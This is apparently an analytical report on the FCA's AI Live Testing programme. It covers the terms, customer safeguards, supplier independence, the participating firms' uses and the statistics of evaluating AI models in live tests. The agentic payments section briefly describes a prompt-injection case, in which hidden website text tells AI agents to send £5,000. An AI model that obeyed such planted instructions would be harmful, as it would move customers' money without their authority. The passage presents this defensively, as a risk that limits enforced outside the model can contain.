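The FCA can suspend or end the whole programme, or one firm's participation, at its "absolute discretion". Each place is for a particular use of AI. A firm that changed that use, for example by turning a tool for checking documents into one that approves loans, would have to discuss the change with the FCA and might lose its place. The same applies if the product proves immature or the work makes too little progress.

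Losing a place doesn't by itself require a firm to switch off its AI system, because the programme never gave it permission to run one. The firm could keep running the system without the FCA's help as long as it followed the ordinary rules. To force a regulated firm to stop, the FCA would have to use its separate legal powers to impose requirements on it.

The revised terms still offer no safe harbour and don't promise to keep a firm's disclosures from supervisors. Towers writes that participants give the FCA "material intelligence" about what is happening in practice, including key risks. A cautious firm should assume that its supervisors could learn of a serious problem it reveals in a test.

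### What protects customers during a test

The FCA described the second cohort's trials as taking place in a controlled live market with real customers (Retail Banker International, 2026). The controls vary by test. Each firm must have appropriate safeguards, including a way to deal with potential harm, and it works these out with the FCA.

The 2025 proposal suggests some possible safeguards. The hypothetical lender could cap the number of loans during the test, have staff review the model's decisions, and set up a "stop button" procedure for problems. A cap limits the damage from unforeseen errors. If the lender lets the model decide only 500 applications in the first month, a serious fault can affect at most 500 people before the first monthly review. However, the FCA makes none of these measures compulsory for all participants, and the terms include no maximum number of customers or special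 compensation scheme.

The usual protections still apply unless the FCA has waived or modified a particular rule. A retail firm must still follow the Consumer Duty during a test.

The FCA does not require firms to tell customers that they are part of a test, ask for their consent or offer them a service without AI. Under data protection law, a firm that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, such as refusing a loan, must tell them about it and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. But the firm does not have to mention AI Live Testing, and many uses of AI aren't covered. For example, a chatbot that gives poor general information may not be making a decision about anyone.

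Customers who know that a new AI system produced an answer have more reason to check it. For a product that could affect their savings or access to credit, a short notice with a way to reach a member of staff seems worth a small loss of realism in the test. The loss arises because customers who know about a test may behave differently. Other arguments against a notice are that firms rarely announce changes to their software and that a test with the regulator watching may be safer than an ordinary launch.

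The terms don't create a separate complaints process, so customers complain to the firm in the usual way. The firm normally has eight weeks to reply. If the customer is still unhappy, they can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and some small businesses and can order compensation. If the participant is a technology supplier, the customer would usually complain to the financial firm that used its product.

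This works best when the harm is obvious. Someone whose payment doesn't arrive will notice, but someone who gets a slightly worse interest rate because of a faulty model probably won't, so they have no reason to complain. Such customers depend on the firm to monitor its results, find everyone affected and put things right.

### Advai's role and its independence

Advai's listing on the government's Digital Marketplace includes adversarial stress testing (feeding a system difficult or deceptive inputs to see where it fails), red-teaming (having testers act as attackers) and bias analysis. The company also offers to measure a model's uncertainty and prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The listing describes Advai's services in general, and the FCA does not specify in the terms which of these methods Advai uses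 with participants.

The FCA advertised the contract in July 2025. According to the tender notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), the supplier would help identify risks and explore ways to evaluate each system, and would contribute to publications. Quality counted for 70% of the score and cost for 30%. The FCA skipped preliminary discussions with the market to meet its timetable.

A procurement record from the Cabinet Office (2026) shows 14 bids, of which seven reached the final stage. Advai won with a price of £280,560 excluding VAT for about nine months from 23 September 2025. In May 2026 the FCA used an option to extend the contract to 18 September, which raised its value to £374,080 but kept the monthly price at about £31,000. Testing may continue until the end of the year, so the FCA would need another extension to keep Advai until then. The latest possible end date in the record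 is 29 January 2027.

The FCA's summary of responses to its 2025 proposal doesn't attribute opinions to individual companies, so it doesn't show what Advai recommended. Advai was working for the FCA before the consultation closed. A contract notice from the FCA (2025) shows that Advai started a £100,000 project on 2 June 2025 to explore options for building "testing and evaluation regimes". The project ran until 14 July, six days after the tender for AI Live Testing opened. The notice doesn't mention the programme, and the later contract went through an open competition, but Advai had the advantage of already knowing the FCA as a customer.

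It has since won another FCA contract, for on-demand testing of a system under development, which Stotles' procurement listing *Project Libra* values at about £448,000. The three contracts together are worth roughly £900,000.

Advai helps the FCA work out what good AI testing looks like and also sells AI testing, so its independence matters. The company says its role in the programme includes "forging best practices". If the resulting advice favours extensive outside testing, or methods Advai specialises in, the company could gain customers. It also has a reason to want the pilot to look successful, because the FCA may make the programme permanent.

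The FCA also gives Advai everything that firms provide, including their applications, so Advai can learn about the plans of firms that never get a place. To protect this information, the Advai staff involved have signed confidentiality agreements and use FCA laptops, email addresses and systems.

Other arrangements limit Advai's influence. The FCA pays it, so its fee doesn't depend on a participant's goodwill, as the fee of a consultant hired by a bank might. An FCA panel chooses the firms, the FCA decides whether they stay, and Advai has no power to certify a product. The FCA also assessed conflicts of interest for the contract, but the procurement record lists the assessment as "Not published".

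These safeguards protect against leaks and favouritism towards a participant better than they protect against Advai's interest in the advice. The terms do not prevent Advai from selling its services to a participant after a test, although the contract or the unpublished assessment may. The FCA could address much of this concern by publishing a summary of the assessment and having testing specialists with no stake in the programme review any methods it recommends to the industry.

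## The firms in the two cohorts and what they are testing

The FCA has admitted 14 firms to AI Live Testing. Seven joined the first cohort and eight the second, with Scottish Widows in both. For each cohort the FCA published a list of firms and a list of uses, but it did not say which firm was testing what. A few firms have since said what they are testing.

### The first cohort

The first cohort started in October 2025, according to Towers, but the FCA did not name the firms until early December. Mortgage Solutions (2025) reported on 3 December that they were Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. NatWest and Santander are large high-street banks, and Monzo is an app-based bank. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, sells pensions and investments. Gain Credit lends online, and Homeprotect is a specialist home insurer. The announcement does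 not describe Snorkl.

Many of the applications concerned retail finance. In its announcement, the FCA (2025) mentioned debt resolution, financial advice, customer engagement, complaints handling, and help with spending and saving decisions.

In debt resolution, an AI system might use the income and spending of a borrower who has missed two payments to propose a repayment plan. Borrowers can use it outside office hours, and some would rather type to a machine than discuss their debts on the phone. But if the system overlooks an irregular cost, such as childcare in the school holidays, the plan will fail within months. The lender also has an interest in recovering its money quickly, so somebody needs to check that the plans don't put fast repayment ahead of what the borrower can afford.

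A complaints system can sort incoming messages, summarise a case's history and draft a reply. The serious error is failing to recognise a complaint. If a customer writes "I've asked three times why you declined my card" and the system files it as a question, the customer may never get a formal response or learn that they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

Tools for spending and saving use a customer's transactions. One might detect that an account usually runs short in the last week of the month and suggest moving money into it. The same tool could harm a customer by encouraging them to lock money away just before an annual bill that was missing from its data.

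Almost all respondents to the FCA's 2025 proposal pointed out that AI systems can give different results for identical inputs, according to FS25/5. Two borrowers with the same debts might therefore get different repayment plans. A few respondents wanted the programme to develop ways to measure how fair and accurate a language model's answers are, especially for vulnerable customers who might get incorrect guidance.

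The first cohort tested for roughly six months, according to Retail Banker International. The FCA's announcement came too early for results, and its evaluation is not due until early 2027. News about a participant's other AI projects is weak evidence about its live test, because large firms run several projects at once. For example, in the week the FCA named the first cohort, FStech's *Scottish Widows trials AI to boost marketing compliance* described a separate pilot at the company. That pilot might not have qualified for AI Live Testing, which can exclude marketing uses.

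Homeprotect is a similar case. Its parent company, Avantia, launched a tool called Holmes to detect fraudulent home insurance claims. ECI Partners' *Avantia launches industry-leading AI tool to tackle fraud in home insurance* (2025) announced the launch on 31 July, while applications for the first cohort were open. In *Blending People, Data and Technology to Redefine the Claims Experience*, Homeprotect's chief operating officer, Woodhouse (2025), described a wider effort to change how the insurer handles claims. The timing suggests Holmes could be the tool Homeprotect is testing, but the FCA did not mention fraud detection among the cohort's uses, so Holmes may be unrelated to the test.

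### The second cohort

For the second cohort, the FCA listed five uses: targeted support for investments, credit score insights, agentic payments, anti-money-laundering detection and Know Your Customer checks. Reuters corrected its article *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact* (2026) because an earlier version described all eight firms as testing targeted support, when only Lloyds had a confirmed link to it.

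| Firm | Business | Use in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Aereve | Compliance | The FCA has not said |
| Barclays | Retail and investment banking | The FCA has not said |
| Coadjute | Compliance platform for the property market | Anti-money-laundering checks, judging by Coadjute's announcement |
| Experian | Credit reference agency | The FCA has not said |
| GoCardless | Payments between bank accounts | Agentic payments, confirmed by GoCardless |
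| Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows) | Pensions and investments | Targeted support, according to Reuters |
| Palindrome | Probably AI agents for wealth managers | The FCA has not said |
| UBS | Wealth management and investment banking | The FCA has not said |

Rusu told UK FinTech Week that the cohort was working on both wholesale and retail uses. Wholesale finance is business between professional institutions, such as trading bonds. Barclays and UBS may be doing the wholesale work, since both have large investment banks, but both also serve individuals, and several of the listed uses would suit either bank.

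Little is public about Aereve. *AI and the FCA* (Gay, 2026), an article for financial advisers, places it "in the compliance space", which could cover anti-money-laundering work but also many other kinds of compliance work.

Palindrome is probably the company of that name that sells AI agents to wealth managers and private banks. Unity Wealth's *Palindrome AI*, a product listing, says that the product automates client onboarding, annual reviews and compliance reviews, and that firms with more than $100 billion in assets already use it. The managing director of one customer, the wealth manager Foster Denovo, told Private Banker International that the system could draft suitability letters in minutes.

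A suitability letter explains why an investment is right for a particular client, so an error in one can matter a great deal. Suppose a client told their adviser they would need the money in two years to buy a house, and the system leaves this out of the letter. The letter may still read well and make a persuasive case for a fund meant to be held for ten years. An adviser who approves twenty drafts in an afternoon may not notice the omission, though they would have had to think about the client's plans if they had written the letter from scratch.

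### Targeted support for investments

Until 2026, UK firms could help people with investments mainly through guidance or advice. Guidance is general information, such as how a pension fund works. Advice is a personal recommendation, for which the firm must examine the customer's circumstances and take responsibility for whether the product suits them. A growing number of people cannot afford advice or find an adviser, and many of them get only guidance, which doesn't tell them what to do.

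Targeted support lies between the two. The Treasury made it a new regulated activity, and the FCA's rules for firms took effect in April 2026. A firm with permission to offer it can group customers with similar circumstances and suggest something designed for the whole group.

Suppose a 45-year-old customer has kept £40,000 in a savings account for years. Under guidance, the firm can explain that inflation reduces the value of cash. Under targeted support, it might place the customer in a group of people with large cash savings, no expensive debts and no need for the money within five years, and suggest a diversified fund. A full adviser would also ask about the customer's health, family, tax position and retirement plans, and might recommend paying off the mortgage instead.

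An AI system could help by asking questions in ordinary language, working out which group the customer belongs to and explaining the suggestion. The first danger is that it puts the customer in the wrong group. The customer might mention "a bit on the cards", meaning £9,000 of credit card debt at 25% interest, and the system might not ask how much. Paying off the debt would almost certainly help this customer more than investing in the fund.

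Another danger is that the conversation turns into advice. A customer who gets a suggestion will often ask, "But is it right for me?" A chatbot may answer yes and give reasons based on what the customer has said. The firm would then have made a personal recommendation without the checks that advice requires. A human agent can learn to stop at that point, but a language model needs controls that detect the question however the customer phrases it.

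Reuters also reported experts' concerns that algorithms could amplify mistakes and leave firms unable to explain their advice. Such mistakes could affect many people at a firm as large as Scottish Widows, which has more than 6.5 million customers. If a tool reached a tenth of them and put 1% of those in the wrong group, about 6,500 people would get a suggestion meant for a different group.

Scottish Widows also has an AI guidance tool, which Reuters treated separately from the FCA test. In April 2026 Lloyds was piloting it with a small group of customers and planned to widen access later in the year. The chief executive of Scottish Widows compared it to a "satnav", which shows people the options but leaves the decision to them. The company's app now includes a conversational feature called InvestAI. Hassall-Marlow's *How AI is becoming a pensions powerhouse*, an article sponsored by Scottish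 Widows, reports that 92% of users feel very positive about the feature.

That figure is not a result from AI Live Testing. It also measures whether people liked the tool, and most customers cannot tell whether an answer about pension tax is correct. Someone who gets a clear, friendly but wrong answer may give it the top rating and discover the mistake years later.

The public seems fairly cautious about AI in pensions. In a YouGov survey of 6,224 adults that Scottish Widows published in August, 48% worried that AI might give wrong or unsuitable pension advice. *Expert-backed AI earns pension savers' trust* (Herrero-Bullich, 2026) reports that only 10% of retirees would be comfortable with AI suggesting the best way to withdraw their pension. People were more willing to let AI explain jargon (42%). Targeted support requires more trust than explaining jargon, because the customer gets a suggestion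 to act on.

HSBC told Reuters that it was also studying how to use AI in wealth management under the new framework.

### Credit score insights

A credit reference agency collects data about how people borrow and repay, which lenders use to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. A credit score, which at Experian runs up to 1,250, summarises part of that data for the customer. Many people know their score but not why it fell, and a language model could explain the reasons in plain words and suggest what to do.

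Experian is the most likely firm to be running this test, but neither the announcement nor Rusu's speech links the two. In August 2026 the company added personal credit scores to its app inside ChatGPT, the first time UK consumers could see their own score within an AI platform. Experian designed the app to show the score in a secure window and keep it from the AI model. This protects privacy, but the model cannot tailor its answers to the customer's score. Users have to go to Experian's own app or website for a full report and tips on improving their score.

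SiliconANGLE's *Experian takes consumer financial guidance to the next level* (2026) describes the same tension in another Experian product, a virtual assistant. Experian knows a great deal about people's finances, and using more of that information makes the assistant both more helpful and more intrusive.

The main risk of credit score insights is a plausible but wrong explanation. Suppose a customer's score has dropped because they missed a phone bill, but the system attributes the drop to an old credit card they rarely use. The customer closes the card, which reduces their available credit and can lower the score further, while the phone bill remains unpaid. If they then apply for a mortgage, the mistake could cost them far more than the bill.

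A system can also explain a credit score correctly when the data behind the score is poor. When the FCA proposed closing gaps in credit files in 2026, it said that people may struggle to get credit or face a greater risk of unaffordable lending if credit reference agencies hold little information about them. A recent immigrant with a good income and no UK borrowing history might get an accurate account of why their score is low, but they need a lender that will consider other evidence.

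Experian may also have a conflict of interest. Its ChatGPT app compares current accounts as well as showing credit scores, and a company that explains a customer's financial problem is well placed to sell them a product as the solution. A live test of such a tool should check whether its suggestions improve customers' finances, as well as whether its explanations are accurate.

### Agentic payments

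GoCardless, which collects payments directly from bank accounts for more than 100,000 businesses, is testing agentic payments. Radcliff (2026) writes in *AI agents are about to become your customers*, on the company's website, that GoCardless joined the programme to speed up the development of a secure way for AI agents to pay from one bank account to another. The company had already run internal hackathons to demonstrate such payments.

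A customer might tell an AI agent to find a cheaper energy supplier and pay the bills, up to £150 a month. The customer's bank confirms their identity and records the permission. The agent compares suppliers, chooses one and requests a payment. The payment system checks the request against the limit before any money moves. In the UK, a variable recurring payment can work this way. The customer authorises a company once to take payments of different amounts within agreed limits, and can cancel the permission at any time.

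The most important safeguard is that the payment system enforces the £150 limit outside the AI model. A dishonest website could hide text that instructs visiting agents to send it £5,000, and a badly protected agent might follow the instruction, but the payment system would still block the payment. The limit would not stop the agent from paying £140 to a fake energy company or choosing a real one with a terrible contract.

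Agents may also deal with other agents. A few respondents to FS25/5 noted that firms usually evaluate AI models one at a time but increasingly chain them together, so tests need to cover how the models interact. A shopping agent that works well on an ordinary website may behave differently when the seller uses an agent to persuade it to spend more.

Radcliff reports that GoCardless surveyed 300 people who make payments, and 61% said they would give an AI agent some control if there were guardrails. More than half said they would want to approve transactions of up to £25 themselves. If people behave this way, agents will save them less effort than the industry hopes, since they would still have to approve the weekly groceries. But people often say they want control and then tire of the notifications, so the live test could be more informative than the survey.

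GoCardless also has a commercial argument for bank payments. Radcliff says card systems were built for people and that bank payments suit agents better, because customers can set limits and revoke permission. In *The race for the default*, Puckrin, the company's product chief, adds that the UK should rely less on overseas card networks. GoCardless wants to involve Pay.UK, which runs the main systems for payments between UK banks, and Open Banking Limited, which maintains the standards that let other companies connect to bank accounts.

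This argument is partly persuasive, because if every AI agent pays by card from the start, it will be hard for a rival method to catch up. But Visa and Mastercard have launched their own agentic products. Cards also have an advantage that neither article mentions: customers who don't receive their goods can often get their money back through the card company. No card network is in the cohort, so the test may show that bank payments by agents can work, but not that they work better than card payments.

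In July 2026 GoCardless still described itself as part of the cohort. Its *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) argues that regulated banks and payment companies give customers someone to hold accountable when an AI agent makes a payment. Regulators took up the legal question of who is accountable for such payments during the year.

### Anti-money-laundering and Know Your Customer checks

Criminals launder money by moving it through accounts, companies or property until its origin is hard to trace. UK law requires banks and many other businesses, including law firms that handle house sales, to look for signs of this and report their suspicions. They start with Know Your Customer checks, in which they confirm who the customer is, who owns it if it is a company, and what the customer plans to do with the account.

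Traditional monitoring relies heavily on fixed rules. A bank might flag every cash deposit above £10,000, so a launderer deposits £9,500 to avoid the flag. An AI system can look at accounts together and might notice that twelve new customers each deposit about £9,500 and send it to the same company within an hour.

The rules also produce many false alarms. Compliance teams can face thousands of alerts a day (Pniewski, 2026, *KYB Compliance*), and the important ones get lost among the rest. AI can rank the alerts by how suspicious they look. If a bank gets 2,000 alerts a day and its 40 analysts can each review 25, they can review only the 1,000 that the model ranks highest. The model has in effect cleared the other 1,000, even if the bank's policy says that people make every decision.

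Honest customers can suffer when the system is wrong. A bank may freeze a payment or close an account because a pattern looks suspicious, and the law restricts what it can tell a customer about a report of suspected laundering. Someone whose wages arrive from abroad in irregular amounts might lose their account without ever learning why. That makes the mistake hard for them to correct, so the firm has to look for such errors itself.

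Missed money laundering is harder to notice than a false alert, because no customer complains and the bank may never find out. Criminals also change their methods once they learn what triggers an alert. For this reason, some respondents to FS25/5 wanted AI Live Testing to prioritise malicious actors and financial crime, and to test models against realistic attacks.

Coadjute applies these checks to property through a platform for conveyancers, the lawyers and other specialists who handle the legal side of a house sale. *Coadjute Joins FCA AI Live Testing Sandbox* (Insurance Edge, 2026), a reprint of the company's announcement, presents its place in the programme as a step for AI in anti-money-laundering work. The platform verifies identities, checks where a buyer's money came from and produces records for auditors. It combines AI with human compliance staff, and a digital assistant called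 Clara guides buyers and sellers through the process.

For example, a buyer with a salary of £35,000 might have an £80,000 deposit. Software can read several years of bank statements, match £50,000 to regular savings and prompt the buyer to explain a single transfer of £30,000, which may be a gift from a grandparent. If the system cannot read the grandparent's foreign bank statement, an honest buyer could lose the house while waiting for a person to check it. If the system accepts a forged statement, the conveyancer may help a criminal buy property.

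The test lets the FCA see how the technology works before it has to supervise the law firms that use it. In October 2025 the government confirmed that the FCA would take over anti-money-laundering supervision of professional services, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority's supervision of law firms. Coadjute expects this to bring closer scrutiny and more enforcement, which would also help it sell compliance software.

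### Small language models and neurosymbolic AI

The FCA mentioned three technologies in the second cohort: agentic AI, small language models and neurosymbolic AI. It did not say which firms were using them.

A small language model works like the models behind popular chatbots but has far fewer parameters, the numbers set during training. There is no agreed cut-off, but a small model might have a few billion parameters or fewer, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more. A small model is cheaper and faster to run, and a bank can often keep it on its own computers. Customers' data then stays inside the bank, and no supplier can change the model without warning.

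A bank could train a language model to read every message its chatbot is about to send and block any that guarantees an investment return. The task is narrow, and the check has to be fast enough not to keep the customer waiting. The Edinburgh company Aveni is developing language models for UK finance to do this kind of work. According to FF News, they will insert required disclosures, steer conversations to safer topics or block risky answers. Aveni also planned to apply to AI Live Testing with a related product, but the company is not in either cohort.

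Small models usually have less general knowledge and handle unusual wording less well. The bank's model might catch "guaranteed 8% return" but miss "you really can't lose with this one". A firm should therefore test such a model on the ways real conversations go wrong, not just on the phrases it was trained on.

Neurosymbolic AI combines a neural network, which learns patterns from data, with software that follows explicit rules of logic. PYMNTS's *Startup Brings Mathematical Precision to Amazon’s Gen AI* describes it as a way to reduce false statements from generative AI. Imandra, the startup in the title, applies it to finance and regulatory compliance.

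A lender could use a neural network to read an applicant's payslips and a logical rule to decide whether the loan is affordable. Suppose the rule caps repayments at 35% of monthly income. An applicant who earns £2,300 a month could repay up to £805, so the system would refuse a loan with monthly repayments of £900. The lender can state the exact reason for a refusal and prove that the system applies the rule in the same way to everyone. This partly meets respondents' demand for explanations in 2025.

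However, the proof covers only the logic. If the network misreads the payslip as £3,200, the limit rises to £1,120 and the system wrongly approves the loan, even though it applied the rule correctly. The lender still has to measure how often the network misreads documents, and whether it makes more mistakes with some types, such as handwritten payslips from small employers.

### How the cohorts differ

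Most of the uses the FCA described for the first cohort involve a bank, lender or insurer dealing with its own customers. The second cohort keeps some of these but adds wholesale finance and products that businesses sell to other businesses. Those products can still affect consumers. For example, Coadjute's customers are conveyancers, but a faulty check may cause a family to lose the house they are buying.

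Both cohorts mix large and small firms. The first included NatWest, Santander and Lloyds alongside specialists such as Homeprotect. The second includes Barclays, UBS and Experian, which has about 25,200 staff, as well as young technology companies. It also has more companies that supply technology or data to other firms than the first did. This could make the lessons more useful, since one supplier's product may reach dozens of financial firms, but those firms will still have to check how it performs with their own customers.

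The programme also draws on fewer independent organisations than it might appear to. The FCA's release refers to "eight new firms" in the second cohort, but Scottish Widows was also in the first. Lloyds owns Scottish Widows and, like NatWest and Nationwide, backs Coadjute, so it has a stake in two of the eight firms. This doesn't suggest favouritism, because large banks invest in many technology companies.

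Some participants, including Palindrome and NatWest, also helped to shape the programme by responding to the FCA's 2025 proposal before they joined. Others may have responded without agreeing to be named.

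## What a six-month live test can measure

In about six months of live use, a lender can learn which applicants its AI model accepts and on what terms, but much less about who will default, because many defaults happen later. What a test can establish depends on how common an outcome is, how soon it appears and how many customers take part. A firm can work out much of this before the test starts.

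### What a lender watches during a test

In its April 2025 lending example, the FCA suggested measures it might agree with a firm. They include approval rates, interest rates and loan terms for different demographic groups and regions, lending to small businesses, and default rates in good and bad economic times. The table shows estimated times when a lender that collects monthly repayments would have useful figures. These estimates don't come from the FCA.

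| Measure | A problem it could reveal | When figures are available |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates by group and region | The model refuses far more people in one region | Within days or weeks |
| Interest rates and loan terms | Older borrowers pay more than others with the same risk | Within days or weeks |
| Decisions that staff overturn | The model misjudges irregular incomes | Within weeks |
| Missed payments | Borrowers cannot afford their loans | Two or three months into each loan |
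| Defaults | The model underestimates long-term risk | Often after the test |
| Defaults in a downturn | The model works only in good times | Only if there is a downturn |

The safeguards also produce evidence. If staff review some of the model's decisions, the lender can count how often they overturn one and look for patterns. A low count may mean that the model is good or that staff are approving its decisions uncritically. The lender can tell which by adding cases with known answers to the review queue.

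A "stop button" works best with a trigger agreed in advance. For example, the lender might pause the model if approvals in any region fall by more than ten percentage points in a week. Otherwise, managers have to decide under pressure whether a bad week was caused by a fault or by chance. A cap on the number of loans protects customers but limits how much the lender can learn.

Retail firms must monitor customer outcomes whether or not they join the programme. The FCA reviewed how they do this under the Consumer Duty and published its findings in July 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), smaller firms can use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm.

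### Data drift and outcome drift

An ordinary event such as an advertising campaign can cause data drift, in which a model's inputs move away from its training data. Suppose people under 30 made up 20% of the applicants in a lender's training data, and a campaign raises their share of new applicants to 40%. The model now makes many more decisions about a group that was a small part of its training data.

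Financial firms often measure such changes with the Population Stability Index (PSI), which adds up the following quantity for every group:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here the under-30s contribute 0.20 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20), or 0.139, and everyone else contributes −0.20 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80), or 0.058. The total is just under 0.2. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, but that such thresholds lack a theoretical basis. By that threshold, the doubling in the share of young applicants in this example would not count as significant.

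A firm can check for data drift from the first day, because the check needs only the model's inputs. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a working model that predicts whether customers would default if they got a higher credit limit. Its developers continuously compare every input field, such as transaction amounts and descriptions, with the training data.

Outcome drift, such as a change in whom a lender accepts or refuses, can occur even if the model remains accurate. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 8%. Heating bills rise sharply, and the model correctly predicts more defaults among people in badly insulated homes. In a town with many such homes, approvals fall from 65% to 45%. A lender that tracks only the model's accuracy won't notice this fall.

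A model can also rank borrowers as well as before while its estimates of their risk become badly wrong. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained three types of model on loans that the US platform LendingClub made in 2013, and tested them on loans from 2016. They measured ranking by the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid, so guesswork would score 50%. The models scored 61% to 65% on loans from 2013 and 62% to 66% on loans from 2016. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted risks were now wrong by seven to eight percentage points on average.

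A lender that checked only the ranking would have seen nothing wrong. It would have kept charging interest rates based on the old level of risk and approved many loans it would have refused if it had known the true risk.

The cause of the change is unclear. The dataset leaves out loans that were still unresolved, so the 2016 loans may include too many that failed quickly. Shoeibi and colleagues also altered some outcomes to see whether their checks would respond. The checks responded clearly only to the largest alteration, to about 9% of the outcomes, and only in one type of model. They could therefore have missed subtler changes in who defaults.

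The hardest change to detect is one in the link between inputs and outcomes. For example, fraudsters might learn to imitate their victims' usual payments, so that more payments are fraudulent but they look the same as before. Solozobov simulated several kinds of change in a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and withheld the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Monitoring without those outcomes detected changes in the inputs every time, but it missed changes in the link when the inputs stayed the same. Better software cannot solve this, because nothing the firm can observe has changed.

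Solozobov calls the wait for outcomes the "blind period". It lasts 30 to 180 days for fraud but may last years for loan defaults, according to a companion study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). A six-month test can therefore be long enough to judge at least some of a fraud model's decisions but is much less suited to a lending model.

### Telling harm from chance

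The figures in this example are invented. A lender randomly assigns applicants to its old model or a new AI model until it has made 3,000 loans with each. Three months into each loan, 105 of the old model's borrowers (3.5%) are in arrears, compared with 120 of the AI model's (4.0%).

The difference is 0.5 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two arrears rates and n is the number of loans in each group, the 95% margin of error is:

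1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

= 1.96 × √[(0.035 × 0.965 + 0.040 × 0.960) ÷ 3,000] ≈ 0.0096

The margin of error is about 1 percentage point. The AI model might have lowered arrears by up to about 0.5 points or raised them by up to about 1.5, so the lender cannot tell whether the 15 additional borrowers in arrears are due to a worse model or to chance.

It would be a mistake to report this as evidence that the AI model is safe. If the model really does raise arrears from 3.5% to 4.0%, a test of this size will detect the difference less than one time in five. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. The number of loans this requires in each group is:

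n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × 0.072175 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 22,600

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 95% confidence level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many loans.

A large bank might make 45,000 loans in a few months, but a specialist lender might need years. A test that large also raises an ethical problem, because if the AI model's arrears rate is 0.5 percentage points higher, it will put about 113 more people into arrears. With 3,000 loans per group, the lender can reliably detect only a much larger rise in arrears, from 3.5% to about 5%. It should tell the FCA this before the test, so that nobody later mistakes an inconclusive result for a good one.

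The formulas are also valid only if the lender checks the results once. If it checks 20 times at regular intervals and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, it has about a one in four chance of a false alarm when the models are equally good. Solozobov points to newer statistical methods that remain valid however often a firm checks. When deciding whether to pause a model, a lender might reasonably tolerate some false alarms, since a short pause usually does less damage than a faulty model.

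### Loans that fail after the test

Early arrears are only a rough guide to how many borrowers will eventually default. *FSL-BDP* (2026), a study of models that predict when borrowers will default, reports an average predicted time to default of 5.4 months for early defaulters and 20.3 months for late ones. Early defaults cost the lender more because those borrowers have repaid little of what they owe. But a loan that becomes unaffordable in its second year can harm the borrower just as much, and a six-month test will miss it.

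Most loans in a test also have less than six months of history. If the lender makes them at a steady rate throughout the test, they are three months old on average when it ends.

Researchers often handle this problem by leaving out recent loans. *Gradient Boosting Survival Tree with Applications in Credit Scoring* (2019) excluded loans with less than 24 months of data. *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that the share of defaults fell clearly among the newest loans, and removed them because most had not had time to default. If a lender compared new loans from its AI model with older loans from its previous one, the AI model could easily look safer just because its loans were younger.

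The lender should therefore compare loans of the same age and keep tracking them after the test. The FCA envisages monitoring continuing after AI Live Testing, but it plans to evaluate the programme before any loan from the second cohort's tests is a year old. Targeted support takes even longer to assess, because it may take a decade to find out whether a suggested fund was better for a saver than cash.

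### Why two measures of fairness can conflict

Suppose the lender also compares two groups of 1,000 applicants each. Its AI model approves 68% of group A and 58% of group B, a ratio of 0.85. The margin of error on the ten-point gap is about four points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but the FCA's lending example includes no threshold.

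The gap doesn't prove that the model is unfair. In this invented example, fewer people in group B would repay, perhaps because they have less secure jobs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 675 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 672 | 567 |
| Approved applicants who would not repay | 8 | 13 |
| Approval rate | 68% | 58% |

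In both groups, the model approves 84% of the people who would repay and 4% of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are equal. The lender could make the approval rates equal by approving another 100 people from group B. But the error rates would then differ, because people in group B who would repay, or those who wouldn't, or both, would have a better chance of approval than the same kind of applicant in group A.

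This happens with any useful model. Let r be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of those people whom the model approves, and f the share of the others whom it approves. Then:

approval rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)

If t and f are the same for both groups but r differs, the approval rates must also differ unless t equals f, which would mean the model is no better than chance.

The lender has to choose between equal error rates and equal approval rates. Equal error rates give creditworthy people the same chance in both groups, but they don't address why fewer people in group B can repay. Choosing equal approval rates would spread credit more evenly, though some of the additional borrowers may take on debts they cannot afford. For a loan that could cause serious hardship, equal error rates seem like the better choice, as long as the lender also investigates why the groups differ.

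In practice, a live test measures approval rates much better than error rates. The lender refused 420 people in group B, and its own records will never show which 108 of them would have repaid. To estimate how many such people would repay, it could approve a random sample of those the model would refuse, but it would knowingly make some bad loans.

### Rare but serious errors

Some errors matter even if they almost never happen, such as a chatbot telling a customer to cancel insurance they urgently need. Imagine that a firm reviews 3,000 conversations and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

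p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials, where the same problem arises. For 3,000 conversations, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by n, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives almost the same answer.

If the chatbot has two million conversations a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 2,000 harmful answers a year. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the firm would need 30,000 conversations without a harmful answer.

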